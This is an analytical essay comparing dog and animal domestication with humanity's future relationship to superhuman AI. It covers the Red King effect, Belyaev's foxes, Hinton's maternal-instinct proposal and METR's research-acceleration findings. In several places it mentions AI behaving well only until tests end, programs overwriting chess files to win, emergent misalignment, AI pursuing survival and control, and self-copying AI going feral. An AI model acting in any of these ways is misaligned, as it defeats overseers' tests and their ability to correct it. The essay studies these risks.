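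If both species start above two thirds, selfishness spreads in both and the faster one usually wins. If all starting points are equally likely, this happens only one time in nine, while both species start below two thirds four times in nine. In the remaining four cases, one species starts above two thirds and the other below, and the outcome does not depend on speed.

In a book chapter from the same year, Bergstrom and Lachmann explain the advantage in terms of bargaining. Slow evolution "effectively ties the hands of a species", so its partner has to adjust to it.

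Similar effects appear in models of learning. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models how senior and junior researchers decide who is named first on a paper. When the senior researchers are expected to contribute more, they lose more if a collaboration fails, so they adapt faster and accept a convention under which they may not be named first. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025), players who respond less to their payoffs sometimes act against their immediate interests, and more responsive players end up accommodating them.

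### Models that reverse the result

The Red King effect, which favors the slower-evolving species, is fragile. Gokhale and Traulsen modeled groups of 20 in which one generous member was enough to produce the benefit. Selfishness became the better strategy once about 6 percent of the other species was generous. Most starting points were therefore above that threshold for both species, and the faster-evolving species usually gained the advantage.

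Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, varied the payoff the two sides get when both are generous. The slower species has the advantage when this payoff is above 1, as in the table, and the faster species does when it is below 1. The payoff might be below 1 because two partners doing the same job get in each other's way.

Veller and colleagues also added mutation and chance, which occasionally move the two populations from one lopsided arrangement to the other. Over a very long time, with the payoffs in the table, these moves favour the population under stronger selection, which evolves faster. Shorter generations make no difference in the long run. But in large populations under strong selection, the moves are so rare that the populations may never reach this long-run outcome.

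Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* that the advantage could also shift from one species to the other if cooperation brought an extra reward, or if they had unequal payoffs or different numbers of partners. They argue that a host can, in principle, set the rules of the game. If so, the host's position may matter more than how fast it evolves.

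The Red King model assumes that neither side plans ahead, which limits how well it applies to dogs and people. Dogs have much shorter generations than people, so the simplest version of the model would predict generous dogs and selfish people. In the model, generosity spreads through a species when generous members leave more offspring that year, even if holding out would have brought better terms later. A party that plans can refuse a poor deal, make a deliberate threat, build a fence or breed a different partner. People could neuter dogs without waiting for their own genes to change, and in September 1939 many Londoners changed their behaviour towards their pets within a week. Superhuman AI would plan better than people do, so we could not tell from its speed alone which side would get the larger share.

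### A rule for when the stronger party leaves

These mechanisms suggest a simple rule for when a stronger party keeps a weaker one. The rule is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. The stronger party keeps the weaker one while:

(service − best substitute) + attachment > upkeep

Service is the yearly value of the weaker party's work. The best substitute is the yearly value of the next best way to get that work done, minus the value of the resources it would take. Attachment is the most the stronger party would give up each year to keep the weaker one for its own sake, and upkeep is the value of the resources needed to keep it.

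Legumes offer some evidence that the available substitutes affect how a stronger partner treats a weaker one. Underwood and colleagues gave peas a strain of bacteria that fixed nitrogen at about 30 percent of the normal rate. That strain's nodules contained far fewer nitrogen-fixing cells when the plant also had a fully effective strain than when the other strain fixed no nitrogen.

Fertiliser is another substitute. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) note in *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* that legumes typically put less into the partnership when the soil contains more nitrogen. In their experiment with common beans, adding nitrate removed the difference in nodule size between a mediocre strain and a more efficient one. Kiers, however, found that nitrate made soybeans' sanctions more severe, so a substitute does not always have the same effect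 on how a plant treats good and bad partners.

Here is the rule applied to a farm horse and a pet dog, in dollars a year:

| | Service | Best substitute | Attachment | Upkeep | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse before tractors | 300 | 120 | 10 | 100 | +90 |
| Horse after tractors | 300 | 250 | 10 | 100 | −40 |
| Dog, owner settled | 100 | 100 | 3,000 | 1,500 | +1,500 |
| Dog, owner has to move | 100 | 100 | 3,000 | 3,900 | −900 |

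Before tractors, the farmer's best alternative to a horse is a team of oxen, which is slower. After the tractor arrives, the horse works as hard as before and the farmer is just as fond of it, but its work is no longer worth the cost of its feed. The farmer would keep the horse only if the attachment were worth more than $50 a year.

The dog is safe from this kind of competition. Its owner keeps it even though an electronic alarm can already guard the home equally well. But if the owner has to move and the only flat that allows dogs costs an extra $200 a month, the owner may give the dog up while loving it as much as before. Premise 4 requires an owner who would keep the dog at any price.

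### Horses, cats, chickens and cattle

American farms followed the rule fairly closely. They had about 250,000 tractors in 1920 and 3.4 million in 1950, while the number of horses and mules fell from about 25 million to fewer than 8 million. Upkeep mattered too, since feeding these animals took more than a fifth of the country's cropland in 1915. Many farmers who bought tractors let their horses work into old age and stopped breeding new ones, but others sold them for slaughter, and some of the meat went into canned dog food.

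The number of horses recovered decades later. The United States now has nearly 7 million, and people keep most of them for riding, racing and showing. This fits the rule if the pleasure of riding counts as a service that no machine provides. But the recovery came too late to help the horses that farmers had sold.

Cats also lost much of their work once people had poisons, better traps and food in sealed packaging, yet Americans keep more than 60 million of them. People were fond of cats, and cats were cheap to feed. Clay litter, which went on sale in 1947, also made it easier to keep them indoors. But nobody measured people's attachment to cats or horses beforehand. If we infer it from the fact that people kept the cats and sold the horses, the rule will fit any outcome. To test the rule, researchers would have to measure attachment first and then see who gives up an animal when costs rise.

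Chickens raised for meat do well by the rule as a population, but the individual birds fare terribly. People slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year and breed replacements because few other animals supply meat so cheaply. Farmers kill a typical broiler at about six weeks, when the meat it would add is no longer worth the feed. Breeders have made the birds grow so fast that many have trouble walking. In egg production, hatcheries kill billions of male chicks soon after they hatch because males lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

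The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, offered no such service. People hunted it and turned its grazing land into fields and pasture for their own herds. By the 16th century the last known aurochs lived in the Jaktorów forest in Poland, where the king's gamekeepers protected them. There were 38 in 1564 and four in 1601, and the last one, a cow, died in 1627. There are now about 1.5 billion cattle. People had more valuable uses for the aurochs' land, so it could die out without anyone disliking it. An animal that is useless to a stronger party can still survive, as wolves have in many places, but it needs land that nobody else wants or people willing to protect it.

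### Why dogs are a biased sample

An argument from dogs relies on one of the best outcomes any species has had with people. The physiologist and writer Jared Diamond counted 148 large wild plant-eating mammals that people might have domesticated, and they domesticated 14. Of the 32 domestic animal species that Larson and Fuller review, only dogs and cats (about 6 percent) now live with people in very large numbers mainly as companions. Including rabbits, guinea pigs and other common pets might raise the share to about a quarter, but people also eat many rabbits and guinea pigs.

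Counting individual animals gives a similar result. At any time there are about 27 billion chickens, 1.5 billion cattle and more than 3 billion sheep, goats and pigs. Dogs and cats make up roughly 4 percent of the total, and most of the dogs are not pets. A domestic animal chosen at random is probably being raised for food.

These figures show how much the lesson of domestication depends on the animal chosen as the example. Chickens would support a much grimmer conclusion than dogs, and there are many more of them. The figures are not the odds that people would face with superhuman AI, since humans are not a random domestic animal and AI would not be a farmer.

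Defenders of the comparison can reply that dogs only have to show that a stronger species can become attached to a weaker one, and one case is enough to show that. But anyone who wants to copy the dogs' success also needs to know what caused it, which requires comparing dogs with animals that failed. Pigs are clever and sociable, and some people become devoted to their pet pigs, but people still slaughter more than a billion pigs a year.

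## Whether people could do to superhuman AI what dogs did to people

Dogs have done better with people than almost any other species. Under premise 5, people are to superhuman AI as dogs were to humans, so the causes of dogs' success would also have to be present in people's relationship with AI. In some respects people are much better placed than dogs were. Whether that is enough depends on what people want from the AI, because a stronger party can look after a weaker one for life without doing what it asks.

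### Care, influence and control

Care means the stronger party protects the weaker party's interests because it values them. Influence means the weaker party's wishes affect what the stronger party does. Control means the weaker party can decide a matter even when the stronger party prefers something else, for instance by stopping it.

Care and influence can exist separately. A patient in a coma receives care but has no influence, and a customer has some influence over a shop that does not care about her. A less capable party can also have control without affection on either side. Shareholders, for example, can dismiss a chief executive who understands the business far better than they do, because courts and banks will enforce the decision.

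Most pet dogs get care and have some influence over small matters. A dog that scratches at the door, for example, usually gets let out. But the owner decides whether to open the door, and the dog has no say in whether it is neutered or whether the family moves house. Dogs therefore illustrate care, for those that receive it, and a little influence, but not control.

This is a problem for anyone who cites dogs as an example of alignment, because AI researchers usually want more than care. Conitzer writes that people who talk about aligning AI normally expect to keep much of the say over the outcome, rather than simply trust a superintelligence to get it right.

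### Where the two cases differ

| | Dogs with people | People with superhuman AI | Are people better placed than dogs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | More than 15,000 years | Possibly a few years | No |
| Foresight | None | People can see the problem coming | Yes |
| Design | Dogs did not make humans | People build and train the AI, for now | Yes |
| Communication | Barks, looks and gestures | Language and formal agreements | Yes |
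| Dependence | People could mostly manage without dogs | AI needs people now but may not later | Only at first |
| Parental motives | Humans already had them | None, unless training creates them | No |
| Changing one's own motives | Very hard for humans | Possibly easy for AI | Unclear |
| Replacing the weaker party | Possible, but owners love particular dogs | AI might make something it likes better | Probably not |
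| Ability gap | Wide, but both are social mammals | Could be much wider | No |
| Number of stronger parties | Billions of people who differ | Perhaps a few systems with many copies | Probably not |

Dogs needed a long time because selection works slowly, through the failure of some animals to survive or breed. If people did to AI what dogs did to people, people would be the ones under selection, an outcome few have in mind when they find the dog story comforting. The AI would favour the humans it found most agreeable, and after hundreds of generations their descendants might be very good at pleasing it.

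People have an advantage over dogs because they can make their mistakes on weaker systems first. Developers can train a model, find that it behaves badly and discard it within months. This partly makes up for having less time than dogs had, provided that methods that work on a weak system still work on one more capable than its developers. If they don't, developers may not get a second attempt.

People can plan for superhuman AI, whereas wolves did not foresee what humans would become and could not have prevented it. They can pass laws, test systems before releasing them, or decide not to build superhuman AI at all. Conitzer excludes this last option from his definition of alignment, but it is the largest advantage people have over dogs. Planning also has a drawback, because a capable AI could work out that people are trying to shape it, recognise when they are testing it, and behave well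 only until the test is over. Humans had no such plan to discover when they grew fond of dogs, because nobody was trying to manipulate them.

People also have the advantage of designing the stronger party, but designers do not always get what they intend. Rogelberg's *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025) mentions research in which AI programs playing chess overwrote the game's files instead of finding better moves. In a sense, this met their developers' goal of a program that won. People will also lose this advantage if AI takes over designing its successors.

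The number of stronger parties matters because dogs could often find another human to help them when one rejected them. A dog that one family threw out might win over the neighbours, and in Delhi some people went to court against others on the dogs' behalf. Copies of a single AI system would probably share the same motives, so people who failed to win over one copy would fail with all of them. With several systems that had different motives, people would have more chances to find an ally but would also be more likely to make a dangerous enemy.

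Premise 5 is false in the form the argument needs. Dogs succeeded mostly because of motives humans already had and a great deal of time, and people cannot count on either with AI. People instead have foresight, language and the chance to design the AI. These advantages may be more useful, but dogs had none of them, so the history of dogs cannot show how well they work.

### Mothers and babies

Hinton's proposal is meant to supply the missing motive. According to Rogelberg, he told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that a smart AI agent will quickly acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Both help with almost any goal, because an agent that is switched off can't achieve anything and one with more control can achieve more. The Decoder reported that Hinton therefore thinks keeping AI permanently subservient will not work. He wants developers to give it something like a mother's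 instincts instead, with people in the position of the babies (Fortune, 2025).

Hinton describes the mother as "being controlled by her baby", but "influenced" is a better word. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed four times a night, but it can't stop her from having it vaccinated, and she decides where it lives and what it eats. Mothers and babies also may not be the only model of a less intelligent party directing a more intelligent one, since shareholders regularly direct executives and voters direct politicians. Hinton could fairly answer that executives and politicians are only somewhat cleverer than the people they answer to, and that the courts that hold them accountable are also run by humans.

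The proposal differs from the dog story at the most important step. Puppies benefited from a tenderness that humans had already evolved for babies, but AI has no such evolutionary history. Language models can describe a mother's love in detail because they learn from human writing, but knowing about a motive is different from having it. Developers would have to create the motive in AI, and Hinton has said it is not clear to him how they could do so technically. Dog domestication doesn't show how to do this, because dogs relied on an instinct that humans already had.

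Parental care is also conditional. In the late 18th century, parents in Paris left thousands of babies a year at the city's foundling hospital, where most of them died. Many of those parents were desperately poor, and some probably loved the babies they gave up. An AI with a human mother's instincts would be safer than one without them, but human mothers have not always been able to care for their children, and people would need the AI to be more dependable than that.

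A superhuman AI might also be able to rewrite its own motives. Hinton expects that most caring AIs would not want to, "because they don't want us to die". This reasoning is sound, because an agent judges a change to its motives by the motives it has now. A father offered a pill that would stop him loving his daughter would refuse it, because he would foresee that she would suffer. But an AI with slightly wrong motives would defend them just as firmly. That makes it more important for developers to get the motives right the first time, and Hinton's argument gives no reason to think they can.

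Hinton says only that "most" of these AIs would keep the instinct, so people would also need protection from the rest. The caring AIs might provide it if they were stronger than the others. But they might fall behind if caring for people took resources that an uncaring AI could use for its own growth.

At the same conference, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection, in this report's terms, was that care is not enough. LeCun's plan to hard-code subservience along with empathy would in principle leave people with more control. Li and LeCun disagree with Hinton partly about what people should want and partly about what they can get. If Hinton is right that no one can keep a superhuman AI subservient, a plan that depends on its obedience would leave people unprotected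 once it stopped obeying, whereas an AI that cared about people could still care about them after that.

Hinton is more hopeful about politics. The Decoder reports that he sees room for international cooperation because every country wants AI that supports people rather than replaces them. Governments do share that interest, but each may still prefer to be first, and a country that slowed down to work on giving AI maternal instincts would need a way to know that its rivals had done the same.

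### Why people do not trade with ants

An AI that did not care about people might still trade with them. *We don't trade with ants* (2023), by the AI researcher Katja Grace, responds to the common objection that people do not trade with ants. Grace argues that the comparison fails because people cannot explain a bargain to ants, whereas an AI that can speak human languages could explain one to us. She points out that ants could clean the insides of pipes, drive other insects off crops, mend cracks too small for human hands, or leave the kitchen so that nobody had to poison them. She guesses that a colony of a million would work for about $5 worth of food a day.

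Dogs fall between ants and people. A sheepdog can learn what a dozen whistles mean and will accept a biscuit as a reward, but nobody can agree with a dog on what each side will do next month. People can make such agreements, write them down and check whether the other party has kept them. Grace's argument therefore implies that people have an advantage over dogs as well as ants.

The ability of people and AI to communicate removes one reason to expect no trade between them, but it doesn't show that they would trade. European colonists could talk to the Indigenous peoples of the Americas, signed treaties with many of them, and took much of their land anyway. A stronger party has reason to trade only if it can't get what it wants more easily by force. Even then, the weaker party can rely on an agreement only if breaking it would leave the stronger one worse off.

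The weaker party must also have something the stronger one wants enough to trade for. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because the better one's time is limited. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that this does not guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. Suppose an hour of someone's work is worth 10 cents to the AI, but the land and energy that keep that person alive for an hour are worth a dollar to it. The AI then gains more by taking the land and energy than by trading for the work. Similarly, being able to pull a plough did not save farm horses after the tractor arrived.

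### How long people will stay useful

People are useful to AI now because they build, power and repair it. The best recent evidence on how long this could last concerns the research that makes AI better. Anthropic gave METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, access to internal company data, and METR reported what it found in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

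Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. But without human help, AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

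Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Including other companies' models in the calculation lowers the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its own figures suggest, or its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Google DeepMind reached a more reassuring conclusion a month earlier. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, and said that humans remained involved although AI had automated some components. But in an interview at the end of November, the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*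 (2026). He meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true, since AI can help with many steps while the slowest steps still limit the overall speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but perform unevenly.

AI cannot yet replace the staff of a small research group either. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could not yet automate Epoch.

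This evidence shows that people are still necessary, but it may give little warning of when they will stop being so. If a research project takes ten days of human work and AI can do five of those days' work almost instantly, the project takes five days, and a person is still busy throughout. If AI can do nine days' work, the project takes one day, so research goes ten times as fast but still needs a person. Once AI can do the last day's work too, the project needs no one. Real research also needs computing power and time for experiments, so it would not speed up this neatly. But people could still be essential, and seem more valuable than ever, shortly before AI could do without them.

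Some forecasters think this point is close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, leads the company's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of the year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz, though very worried, accepts that the estimates could be wrong, that progress could hit a bottleneck or that the companies could stop.

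The companies may also be slow to recognise when they have reached that point. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

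AI that could do all its own research would still need people for some time to run power stations, mines and chip factories and to replace broken parts in data centres. Robots that can do this work might arrive years after software that can do the research. How many years is hard to say, partly because designing better robots is itself research that the AI could do. Until then, the AI would need the people who did this work, but it would have no comparable reason to keep everyone else.

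Usefulness alone also does not secure good treatment, as chickens show. It mainly helps people by giving them bargaining power while it lasts. Workers who could shut down a data centre can insist on conditions, and a government whose engineers are still needed can insist on inspections. People can bargain with their usefulness, as dogs never could in thousands of years of being useful, but they would have to act together and before the AI could replace them. A company that expects to profit from the next model has a reason not to join in.

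### Telling an AI what people want

Conitzer's chapter argues that even if an AI is willing to serve people, whether from instinct or for payment, people might still be unable to tell it what to do. A superintelligent AI would have options that no human has imagined, and human concepts might fit them badly. Nobody can give an example of something no human could think of, so he illustrates the point with ants.

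The humans in his first memoir build bridges for the ants and spear any anteater that comes near. Then a disease kills ants in large numbers. The humans have never studied anything beyond their chores, so they keep giving the survivors exactly the help ants would think to ask for, while colony after colony collapses.

In other memoirs the humans learn about infection but are allowed to help only in ways that the ants can understand. When they are allowed only to give information, they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain a fungus. When they are also allowed to act, they steer infected ants away from the colony. They still are not allowed to develop an antifungal drug, because no ant could recognise it as help, and many of the colonies die.

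Giving the humans more freedom causes other problems. In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals next to the colonies to spear them, and some ants get eaten. An AI mother that enjoyed comforting people in distress could similarly make sure that some people were always in distress.

The last memoir describes a better-intentioned system, in which a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop faster, and an engineer builds the spaceships. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the choice would no longer be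 much like an ant.

Dogs face a milder version of this problem. An owner who did only what a dog could recognise as help would feed and walk it but never vaccinate it against rabies, because the dog would find the injection merely unpleasant. People instead use their own judgement, which has led them to vaccinate dogs but also to breed some with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe.

Unlike dogs and ants, people know that there are things they do not understand. They can therefore give general instructions, such as to ask first or to do nothing irreversible. A patient who knows nothing about anaesthetics can still consent to an operation, set limits on it and ask for a second opinion. This makes Conitzer's problem less severe for people than for his ants. But the patient can rely on the second doctor being independent of the first, and she understands roughly what will happen if she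 refuses. If people knew about their alternatives only from the AI, their consent would mean much less.

How much this matters depends on how far AI surpasses people. If AI ended up only somewhat more capable than the best human experts, people could follow its reasoning with effort and help, and contribute usefully. Conitzer sees no good reason to be confident that AI would stop there, given how recently humans appeared. He acknowledges that many alignment researchers may have a more modest AI in mind, perhaps one that is dangerous because it is very fast or very good at engineering, and that their methods could work well for that.

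He also considers asking a less powerful AI to help align a superintelligent one. This might be of some use, but he expects the weaker AI to understand how things look to a superintelligence about as poorly as people do.

### Life as a pet

Some people would settle for being cared for by superhuman AI, as pets are by people. In 2015, Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, wondered whether humans would become the gods of intelligent machines, their family pets, or ants that they stepped on. Within a few months he had become cheerful about being a pet. "We want to be the family pet," he told a technology conference in Texas, and he said he had started feeding his own dog fillet steak because he wanted to treat it as he would want to be treated. In 2016, Elon Musk told the Code Conference that even a benign superintelligence would leave people so far behind that they would be like house cats.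 He said he did not love the idea, and suggested connecting human brains to computers to narrow the gap.

The case for accepting a pet's life is that the alternatives could be far worse. A well-kept pet has food, shelter, medical care and company, which is more than many people have now. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone could reasonably count such a life as a very good result.

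That result may not be likely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humans would not make the best pets. An AI that wanted something like a pet could probably design a creature it liked better. People did something similar with wolves. They bred some of the wolves' descendants into pugs, and in many places they wiped out the wolves that remained. An AI that was fond of humans in the way people are fond of dogs might well want to improve them.

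But some people value the actual animal. Conservationists spend large sums to keep wild wolves as they are, and most owners would not swap their old dog for a healthier and prettier one. An AI that was attached to people in this way would protect them from being replaced. This attachment is a narrower motive than general kindness, though, and developers would have to aim for it without knowing how to produce even general kindness.

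Conitzer imagines a version in which this works. In his sixth memoir, the ant hill is a sacred concept that nobody may alter, and humans have spread to other planets to defend it. They prevent new diseases, start intercepting meteorites, and plan for the ageing of the sun. The ants are as safe as they could be, but they don't know that other planets exist, and nobody will ever ask them whether they want to visit one.

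For people, this would mean giving up decisions they now regard as their own. An AI that treated humans as a responsible owner treats a dog would decide how many children they had, where they could go and when an illness was no longer worth treating. It might decide all of these things well, but people would have no means of correcting it if it did not. Its affection might not protect them either, since many affectionate owners in London had their pets killed when war broke out in September 1939.

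Conitzer suggests that whether people should be comfortable with this depends partly on moral realism, the view that facts about right and wrong exist independently of what anyone thinks. If such facts exist, a superintelligent AI may be better than people at discovering them, and may also be inclined to act on them. But the right thing to do may not be good for humans. He asks whether people would accept letting humanity gradually go extinct and filling the universe with a particular kind of lizard if that turned out to be right.

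## The reverse comparison, with AI as the domesticated animal

For now, people have far more power over AI than dogs ever had over people. Developers decide how to train each system, whether to release it and when to withdraw it, much as a breeder decides which puppies to keep. If AI is the domesticated animal, people have to give it a good temperament while they are still in charge, and that temperament has to last once they no longer are. Belyaev's silver foxes are the best evidence of how quickly breeding can change an animal's temperament.

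### Breeding foxes for tameness

Belyaev started with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut worked on the experiment from the beginning and continued it after he died in 1985. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes how the researchers chose which foxes would breed. Once a month, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the researchers sorted them into classes. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle put up with handling, and those at the top wagged their tails and whined. The researchers did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change between generations would be mostly inherited.

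In a typical year, the researchers let only 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females breed. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) gives 10 percent of each generation, which is close to the average for the two sexes.

Selection this strict can work fast. Geneticists estimate its effect with the breeder's equation:

gain per generation = heritability × selection differential

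The selection differential is how far the chosen parents are above the average, and heritability is the share of the variation that parents can pass on. Trut reports that about 35 percent of the variation in how foxes reacted to an experimenter was genetic. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Their pups should average about 0.35 × 1.75, or 0.6, standard deviations above that same mean. In one generation, the share of foxes as tame as the original top tenth would rise from 10 percent to about 25 percent.

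In the sixth generation, a few pups began to whimper for attention and lick the experimenters' hands. The researchers created a new "elite" class for them, and it grew steadily:

| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30–35 | 70–80% |
| 58 (in 2017) | About 70% |

An experiment with embryos showed that the change was inherited. In *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, Trut recalls moving embryos between tame vixens and vixens from a separate line bred for aggression. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. One aggressive vixen growled at her tame foster pups when they ran to greet people, and threw them back into the nest.

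The tame foxes' bodies had changed too. After 12 generations, their blood levels of stress hormones were only slightly more than half those of a control group, and they had halved again by about the thirtieth generation. Ordinary farmed pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks, but the tame ones did so at nine weeks or later, which gave them more time to bond with people.

### The dispute over floppy ears

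Many domestic animals have floppy ears, curled tails, white patches or shorter faces, a set of traits that biologists call the domestication syndrome. Belyaev thought that selecting for tameness alone would produce these traits, because genes that affect behaviour also affect how the body develops. Trut reports that such traits began to appear in the eighth to tenth generations. Some also occurred in commercial herds, but at no more than a tenth of the rate.

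*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the foxes' ancestors to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where fur farming began in the 1880s. A promoter of the industry supplied 65 pairs to Russia in 1928. Canadian farmers had deliberately bred foxes with white markings, and a photograph from 1922 shows a man holding a calm fox. Dugatkin's description of the founders as effectively wild is therefore misleading.

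Lord and colleagues collected the published figures for how common each trait was:

| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected foxes | Already present in Canada? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

They counted a trait as a by-product of tameness only if it appeared or spread quickly once selection began, was much more common in the selected foxes, and was most common in the tamest individuals. They found no data on the last point. Both populations were also small enough for chance to produce large differences between them. The curled tails may not even be a separate trait, since foxes raise their tails when excited.

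Other biologists have defended the syndrome. Gleeson and Wilson (2023), in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, cite Zeder's reply that the syndrome isn't refuted by finding signs of it in the founding foxes. The reply is fair, because fur farmers may have begun domesticating the foxes unintentionally. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* calls the criteria too restrictive. Lord, Larson and Karlsson, in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, answered that tameness is the one trait domestic animals clearly share, and that they share it because people define "domestic" by tameness.

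Two further findings make it harder to attribute the other traits to tameness. Shilton and colleagues note that foxes bred for fearful aggression also developed white spots. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found, in a small sample, that the skulls of wild and farmed foxes differed more from each other than the skulls of tame and unselected farmed foxes did.

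None of this casts doubt on the increase in tameness, but it does suggest that the researchers amplified a friendliness some of the foxes already had. When Belyaev tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and he had to stop.

Training an AI for one narrow behaviour can also change others, and the evidence for such side effects is stronger than it is for foxes. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave malicious answers to some questions that had nothing to do with code, although nobody had selected for that behaviour.

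### Breeding and gradient descent

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Developers train it by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps. The training software measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, a quantity called the loss, and calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly higher. It then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the loss:

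new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight of 0.5. The input is 2, so the output is 1, but the desired output is 3. The loss is the square of the error, so it is 4, and its slope with respect to the weight is 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) = −8. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The output rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 1.44. Training a large language model repeats this calculation for billions of weights at once, over an enormous number of examples.

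Gradient descent allows much finer changes than breeding. A fox breeder has to accept or reject a whole animal, so a calm fox with bad teeth passes on both traits. The breeder also has to wait a year for the next generation and hope that it includes a better fox. Gradient descent can change one tendency in a network while barely affecting many others, though Betley's results show that it does not always do so.

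The two methods rely on more similar evidence. The fox researchers selected foxes by how they reacted to a hand. Developers train a language model based on the text it produces, first by having it predict human writing and later through reinforcement learning from human feedback, often with a second model that imitates the people scoring its answers. Gradient descent changes the network's weights, but only according to how each change would affect the score. If two sets of motives would produce the same answers throughout training, they would receive the same scores. Which set the network ends up with would depend on other things, such as which is easier to reach from its starting weights.

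### The hopeful case

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with natural selection in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured traits that left the most descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers should not expect an AI to want what its training rewarded.

Critics of this argument think selective breeding is a better comparison. Like breeders, developers choose the situations a model encounters in training and the behaviour that earns a high score, whereas nobody chose what natural selection would favour in humans. Dogs are also a more encouraging precedent, because most of them behave well around people. That is a fairer test than whether they maximise their descendants in every possible environment, which nobody bred them to do.

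On this view, gradient descent should do even better than breeding, because a language model can describe in detail what people want from a companion, while a dog's genes contain no concept of it. Developers can try to connect that concept to the model's behaviour, for example by rewarding the model for gently questioning a distressed user's false belief. They also have an advantage over parents because they can change what they reward, whereas a child's brain may reward bullying or cheating whatever the parents do.

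These are real advantages, but a good pet's temperament might not be enough in a superhuman AI. A superintelligent dog that loved having an owner might replace people with better owners, much as an AI might replace people with better pets. It would still have exactly the affection its breeders had selected for. Anyone breeding dogs towards superintelligence would need to keep checking, as the dogs became more capable, that they cared about people in particular.

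In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and countries would subject AI to natural selection, which tends to produce selfish creatures. AI systems vary, some spread more than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones, which is all that a minimal definition of natural selection requires. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept this but defend the comparison with breeding, pointing out that dog breeding meets the same definition. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding, so the selection favoured docility. Boudry and Friederich care about whether the selection is blind or guided by someone with foresight.

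They count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI is domesticated, since developers decide which systems to build and copy. They stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. They fear that AI might "go feral" by copying itself without supervision and competing for computing power and money. They agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous.

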